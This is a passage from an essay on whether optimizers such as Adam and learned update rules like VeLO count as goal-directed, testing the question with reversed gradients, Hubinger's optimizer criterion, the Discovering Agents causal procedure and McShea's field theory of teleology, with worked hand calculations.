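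The goal-directed description would win more impressively if a run reached low loss by a route we wouldn't expect from the known mechanisms. Vastola and colleagues give an example. On a loss with two valleys, their planning agent leaves the worse valley, climbs over the hump and settles in the better one. On the two-valley loss used earlier, an agent at 0.96 would have to let its loss rise from 1.29 to about 2.01 to reach a loss of 0.69 on the other side. An agent that gave enough weight to future loss would do so, since its loss would be 0.60 lower from then on, whereas gradient descent stays at 0.96.

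If a learned rule reliably crossed humps in the loss to reach better valleys, on losses unlike those in its meta-training, its behaviour would be much easier to predict from its goal than from a list of mechanisms such as momentum, clipping and a learning-rate schedule. Momentum sometimes carries a rule over a hump too, so the evidence would have to include cases where the better valley lay behind the rule and it turned back. None of the rules that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed could have detected a better valley beyond a hump, because each received only the gradient at its current position.

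### Does anything inside the rule search, or represent a goal?

Another way to settle the question is to look for a goal in the system's internal workings instead of its behaviour. Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a system counts as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, and Adam doesn't meet it, because it computes a single step and takes it without comparing alternatives against an internal objective.

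Some hand-written rules do meet Hubinger's criterion. Line search, for example, tries several step lengths before moving. On (x − 3)² at x = 0, where the gradient is −6, learning rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 would take the parameter to 0.6, 3 and 6, with losses of 5.76, 0 and 9. Line search computes all three losses and chooses 0.5. It scores options and chooses between them in a few lines of code, with no meta-training. Adam doesn't meet the criterion, and neither do the learned rules examined here, because a running sum, a curve that levels off and a schedule each help turn a gradient into a single step. Even VeLO, which receives the loss, receives it only for the current parameters, so it can't score a move before making it unless its network has learned to model the loss.

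A rule could model the loss without searching. As in the previous section, two successive gradients of (x − 3)² are enough to calculate its curvature, 2. Dividing the size of the latest gradient, 4.8 at x = 0.6, by 2 gives the exact distance to the minimum, 2.4. A learned rule whose state contained such an estimate would represent something about the loss surface that Adam does not. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report five mechanisms, none of which is a curvature estimate, although the smaller steps after large gradients would be a crude substitute where large gradients coincide with high curvature.

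*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* requires a goal-directed system to have two separable parts, a fairly compact representation of the goal and a process that pursues it. It conjectures that a system that behaves as if it had a goal will usually have both, at least when the goal is complicated and the environments are varied. It leaves open whether a "grab-bag" of heuristics could produce the same behavior. Learned update rules suggest that it could when the goal is low loss. Celo2, for example, can train a large language model even though it is tiny and receives no loss value. But low loss may be too simple a goal to test the conjecture, because the gradient already indicates which direction lowers the loss at each point.

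The learned rules for reinforcement learning come closer to representing a goal, since the agents that LPG trains learn to encode expected reward. But the agent's predictions encode it, while the rule is the network that shapes those predictions. The rule and agent together contain a stand-in for the goal and a process that acts on it, so the pair is a better candidate for goal-directedness than the rule alone. Hand-written methods with value functions would qualify for the same reason.

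The essay's example of a hidden difference is a maze-solver that could be using either good heuristics or a systematic search. A reader objected in the comments that the two would behave alike only in the mazes somebody had tried. For update rules, this means that different mechanisms should eventually produce different behaviour, provided that experimenters choose conditions in which following the gradient does not lead to low loss.

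## Changing the signal or the consequences

The simplest way to distinguish following the gradient from reaching low loss is to supply a false gradient. An experimenter keeps the loss unchanged, reverses the sign of every gradient before it reaches the update rule, and records where the parameters go. For many rules, a short derivation gives the result without an experiment.

### Why a gradient-only rule climbs

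A rule of the general form, with state h, function F and weights w, makes identical updates on two problems if it starts from the same initial state and receives the same gradient at every step, however different the two losses are. At the first step, F receives the same state and gradient in both runs, so it returns the same new state, which w turns into the same parameter change. The second step therefore also starts from matching states, and so on to the end.

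The reversed gradient of a loss f is the true gradient of −f, so a rule that would descend −f climbs f when given reversed gradients. In a hand calculation on the loss (x − 3)² from x = 0, gradient descent with α = 0.1 receives a first gradient of 6 instead of −6. Over three steps it moves x to −0.60, −1.32 and −2.18, and the loss rises from 9 to 26.9. Adam moves x to −0.10, −0.20 and −0.30, and the loss rises to 10.9. The one-number learned rule with α = 0.5 doubles its distance from the minimum at every step. Meta-training does not prevent this, and a rule that descends ordinary losses quickly will usually climb quickly too.

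The argument also covers rules that receive parameter values or the step count, such as Celo2, because those inputs can also match. For example, the true gradient of −2y² and the reversed gradient of 2y² are both −4y. With α = 0.05, gradient descent started at y = 0.1 moves to 0.12 and then 0.144 in either case, which lowers the first loss and raises the second.

A rule could still learn to treat some gradient patterns as signs of a reversed gradient. On a bowl, the gradient shrinks as a rule descends in small steps and grows as it climbs, so a rule meta-trained only on bowls, half of them with reversed gradients, could learn to turn round whenever the gradient grew. But it would also turn round on a real hump and go back to the saddle point discussed earlier, whereas an ordinary rule would escape to a lower loss.

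### Rules that receive the loss

A rule that receives the loss can detect reversed gradients. Suppose a hand-written rule takes gradient descent steps with α = 0.1 but switches the sign of its steps whenever the last one raised the loss. With reversed gradients on (x − 3)², it first moves from x = 0 to −0.60, and the loss rises from 9 to 12.96. It then switches sign, moves to 0.12 and 0.70, and continues to the minimum.

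So a few lines of code can pass the reversed-gradient test, but they can also do harm. If α·c is 2.5, the steps point in the right direction but are too long, so the loss rises. Switching the sign then makes the error grow faster. A better rule would try a much shorter step before concluding that the gradient was wrong.

The experimenter can also falsify the loss that the rule receives, which gives four conditions:

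| Signals supplied | Rule that follows the gradient | Rule that follows the reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | descends | descends |
| Gradient reversed | climbs | descends |
| Loss reversed | descends | climbs |
| Both reversed | climbs | climbs |

No rule can pass the last condition, because the rule receives exactly the same inputs as in an accurately reported run on −f. The middle two conditions show which signal a rule follows when the signals conflict. They can't show that it follows the true loss, because a rule that relies on the reported loss goes wrong when that report is wrong.

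This experiment would work with few learned rules. Even OPEN, which has more inputs than most, receives neither the loss nor the reward, according to *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024). VeLO does receive the loss. One of its predecessors, which Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) meta-trained on about 6,000 tasks in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, receives both the training loss and the loss on a validation set.

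In VeLO, the loss signals go to a network that handles a whole block of weights at once. This network sets a multiplier for the step size and mixes a bank of stored weights to make the tiny network that computes each parameter's step. The multiplier is an exponential, so it is always positive and can't reverse a step. A change in the mixture could reverse one, but Metz and colleagues describe nothing in VeLO's meta-training that would have favoured such a change. They modified the tasks in several ways, for instance by computing gradients asynchronously or at lower precision, but none of the modifications they name reverses a gradient.

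No published study seems to have given a learned rule a reversed gradient with an accurate loss. The closest evidence comes from runs in which VeLO had the wrong information about how far through training it was. Metz and colleagues let VeLO finish a run, then continued training past the length it had been given at the start. Across 620 tasks, this gave the worst final loss of the four ways of continuing they tested in 52 per cent of cases. In the examples they inspected, the loss tended to diverge slowly. VeLO's loss inputs should have reflected the divergence, yet it didn't recover. When they reset VeLO completely and restarted its training schedule on the partly trained network, the loss often jumped at once, then recovered slowly and only in part. Raising the stated length to cover both runs, which corrected VeLO's information, was the best way of continuing in 49 per cent of cases.

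The rule's schedule seems to outweigh its loss signals. The evidence is indirect because meta-training never included a clock past its end or a run that began from trained parameters, and a goal-directed system can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Nobody varied the loss input by itself. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) removed inputs from an earlier learned rule and found that it worked nearly as well without the training step but failed to converge without momentum. Because the researchers retrained the rule after each removal, the result shows which inputs meta-training needs, but little about how a finished rule weighs them.

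Distributed training provides a test similar to reversing the gradient. Many machines send the signs of their gradients to a server, and some of the machines may be hostile. In *SignSGD* (2022), a simple classifier still learned when some machines inverted their signs. This is consistent with the server taking a majority vote, which works while honest machines outnumber the others. *SignSGD with Federated Defense* (2024) describes a server that tries to decode the hostile signs. It did best when the attackers always or never flipped their signs, and worst when they flipped half of them at random. A machine that always inverts its signs is as informative as an honest one if the server has another source to check it against, but a single rule that receives only gradients has no other source.

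### Honest gradients and the worst point

Adam can end up at the wrong point even when every gradient is correct. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) proves this with one parameter x, restricted to values between −1 and 1. The loss changes from step to step, as it does when each step uses a new batch of data. It is C·x on the first step and every third step after that, and −x on the other steps, where C is a constant greater than 2. The losses over three steps add up to (C − 2)·x, which is lowest at x = −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), Adam goes to x = +1, where the total is highest.

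Setting C = 3 makes β₂ equal to 0.1, which keeps the arithmetic easy to follow. The table gives hand calculations for α = 0.1 after Adam's average of squared gradients has settled into a repeating pattern.

| Step in the cycle | Gradient | Gradient descent moves x by | Adam moves x by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −0.300 | −0.105 |
| Second | −1 | +0.100 | +0.076 |
| Third | −1 | +0.100 | +0.097 |
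| Whole cycle | | −0.100 | +0.068 |

The large gradient enters the average of squares before Adam divides by its root, so Adam's step on that gradient is about a third of what gradient descent would take. With β₂ at 0.1, the large gradient's contribution to the average then decays almost at once, and the two small gradients get nearly full-length steps. Starting from 0, Adam reaches +1 after 45 steps and stays between 0.895 and 1. Gradient descent goes to the other end and stays between −1 and −0.8.

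A β₂ of 0.1 is far from the usual 0.999, and with 0.999 Adam goes to −1 on this problem. But Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ below √β₂, including the usual ones, some problem of this kind sends Adam to the wrong end. They ran one with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, where the loss was 1010x on one step in every 101 and −10x on the rest, and Adam again went to +1. It also did so when the large gradient arrived at random with probability 0.01. Their modification, AMSGrad, went to −1. It divides by the root of the largest average so far, so the large gradient has a lasting effect.

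In the proof that Adam can fail, the problem is chosen after β₁ and β₂ are fixed. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) stresses that different settings need different problems to make Adam fail, and *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) notes that the simplest example covers a single pair of settings. According to *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), the solution is to choose β₁ and β₂ to suit the problem, especially the number of batches in the data.

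Adam gets 0.33 for the goal "+1" on Lee and McShea's test of persistence, well above the bacterium's 0.04, because two of every three moves go up. If someone pushes x down to −1, Adam brings it back to +1 in 84 steps. By Nagel's criteria, then, Adam persistently pursues the worst point. Gradient descent also moves up on two of every three steps, so it gets the same 0.33 for "+1" although it ends near −1. (The signed version of MEG can't distinguish the two rules either, because they always move in the same direction.) Counting each cycle of three steps as one move fixes this, and gives Adam a perfect score for +1 and gradient descent a perfect score for −1.

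Adam is applying its usual formula here, so this isn't a failed attempt at low loss in the way that a missile with a faulty gyroscope fails to hit its target. The behavioural evidence that Adam's goal is "+1" is as good as the evidence on an ordinary problem that its goal is low loss. A test that only follows trajectories needs some way to exclude such accidents.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

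*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent when its policy would change if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it chooses right and 30 per cent if it chooses left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left.

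To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable (the choice, the position, the reward) with a mechanism variable, which determines how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's policy.

1. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which mechanisms respond.
2. If the policy responds to a change in some outcome's mechanism, the experimenter cuts that outcome off from everything downstream of it. A response that survives suggests that the outcome matters for its own sake.
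3. The experimenter cuts the choice off from its effects. If the policy still responds, it wasn't responding because of what the choice achieves, and the procedure doesn't count it as a decision.

For an update rule, the choice is the step, the position is the new parameter value, and the reward is low loss. The mechanisms are the rule, the line of code that adds the step to the parameter, and the loss function. If a programmer changes that line to subtract the step, a frozen learned rule keeps the same weights and Adam keeps the same formula. Neither adapts, so neither is an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat whose heater someone has altered to cool the room, and about most trained reinforcement-learning policies.

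Unlike the rule alone, the rule together with its meta-training is an agent by this definition. If we repeat the meta-training of the one-number rule with the altered line of code, one step from x = 0 lands at −6α, and the score is (−6α − 3)². The outer updates move α from 0.1 to −0.332, then −0.453, and on to −0.5, so the rule again reaches the minimum in one step.

Adam and its designers, taken together, also pass the test, since Kingma and Ba would have written a plus sign if the code had worked the other way. Reddi and colleagues did change the formula when they learned where Adam's steps could lead. An engineer who picks β₁ and β₂ to suit the number of batches adapts in the same way, though the formula stays fixed.

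| System | Change | Does the policy adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen learned rule | the code subtracts its steps | no |
| Adam | the code subtracts its steps | no |
| Learned rule with its meta-training | the same change, before meta-training | yes |
| Adam with its designers | the same change, and the designers know of it | yes |
| A whole training run, with either rule | a different loss | yes |

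In the last row, the choice is the final parameters. Gradient descent on (x − 3)² ends at 3, and on (x − 5)² it ends at 5. If the parameter had no effect on the loss, the gradient would be zero and the run would end where it began whatever the loss was, so the response passes the third step of the procedure. This fits Kenton and colleagues' view that a reinforcement-learning training process is an agent but the policy it produces usually isn't. They add that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

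A learned rule and Adam get the same verdict in every row. The one difference is that an experimenter can rerun meta-training with altered code and observe the result, whereas the claim about Adam's designers rests on what they would have done.

An update rule can also adapt to a change in the loss without adapting well. If the signs in Reddi and colleagues' problem are reversed, so that the best point is +1, Adam goes to −1. Its final position changes with the loss, but always in the wrong direction. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their procedure is correct assumes that agents choose the best available policy after every change, and Adam violates this assumption on this problem.

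Memory makes it harder to decide whether an update rule is an agent. The hand-written rule that switches sign when the loss rises adapts to the altered code within two updates. If its sign counts as part of its policy, it is a candidate for an agent, and it passes the third step of the causal test, because if its updates had no effect, the loss would never rise and the rule would never switch. If the policy is the whole program, including the instruction to switch, the policy hasn't changed and the rule is no more an agent than Adam. Adam's stored averages also change when the code subtracts its updates, since the gradients grow. But they would differ between a steep loss and a gentle one even if Adam's updates had no effect, so they fail the third step. VeLO's internal state could pass or fail, so the causal test might separate a learned rule from Adam here.

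Kenton and colleagues accept that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes and how finely the model divides them. A model that included the steps and parameters but not the loss would make certain parameter values look like the goal. MacDermott and colleagues object that someone has to label the mechanisms by hand, and that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer. These are fair complaints about measuring agency, but they matter less for comparing update rules, provided the experimenter draws the boundary in the same place for both.

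### Is the goal in the rule or in the loss?

If a frozen rule has a goal only in combination with something else, that other thing could be the loss surface rather than the rule's makers. Daniel McShea, co-author of the persistence and plasticity scores, similarly proposes in a web essay on teleology that every goal-directed system consists of an entity moving inside a larger field that directs it. A homing torpedo, for example, moves within the sound spreading from its target ship. The field is present wherever the torpedo starts or strays, which explains both plasticity and persistence without anything in the future acting on the present.

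An update rule fits this description closely. The loss surface covers every value the parameters might take and has a slope at each one. If the loss changes from (x − 3)² to (x − 5)², gradient descent goes to 5 instead of 3 with no change to its formula. This is to be expected on McShea's view, since the direction comes from the field.

McShea also requires some freedom, meaning movement that the field doesn't dictate. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, explain it with a helium balloon. Moving the balloon moves its atoms on average, but each atom can go anywhere inside. McShea says that without occasional errors there would be no persistence, because there would be nothing to recover from. For an update rule, the errors come from the randomness of small batches. Gradient descent with an exact gradient and α·c = 1 makes no errors, so it scores 1 on Lee and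 McShea's measure but lacks the freedom that McShea's theory requires. Babcock and McShea also extend the theory to purely physical systems, and it is hard to see how it would exclude the marble, which moves within gravity and the shape of the bowl.

The cyberneticians' model of purposeful behaviour was a torpedo that follows whichever ship is making the noise. This weakens the objection that a goal isn't the update rule's own if it changes whenever someone swaps the loss. The torpedo's own part is a standing tendency to turn towards sound. The corresponding tendency in gradient descent is to step against whatever gradient arrives, and the loss surface determines where that leads.

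The losses alone don't determine where an optimizer ends up. On Reddi and colleagues' problem, gradient descent and Adam are given the same sequence of losses but go to opposite ends of the allowed interval, and changing β₂ from 0.1 to 0.999 sends Adam to the other end. Metz and colleagues ran their 2020 learned rule on the loss ½·(x − y)², which is zero everywhere on the line x = y. Adam went to the nearest point on the line. The learned rule also moved towards the line, but it drifted along it to the origin, as though the loss included a penalty on large parameters. The slope along the line is zero, so the drift came from the rule.

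The drift may have arisen because Metz and colleagues had meta-trained that rule on validation loss, and small parameters often help a network do well on new data. The hypothesis that the rule has a goal of low loss predicts the approach to the diagonal but not the drift. Adding a goal of small parameters predicts both, but so does a formula with AdamW's weight decay. The drift therefore distinguishes the learned rule from plain Adam, but it isn't evidence of a more sophisticated goal.

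A torpedo that chases a decoy still has a target, but the target is a sound rather than a ship. Similarly, Adam climbs the loss when its gradients are reversed, so if it has a target, the target is a downward slope in the gradients it receives. Reversed gradients could also mislead an optimizer that aimed at lower loss, but it could correct itself if it had other evidence about the loss. Of the learned rules covered here, only VeLO and its 2020 predecessor receive the loss, which could provide that evidence. To find out whether they use it, an experimenter would reverse the gradients partway through a run, keep reporting the true loss, and check whether the steps start to reduce the loss again.
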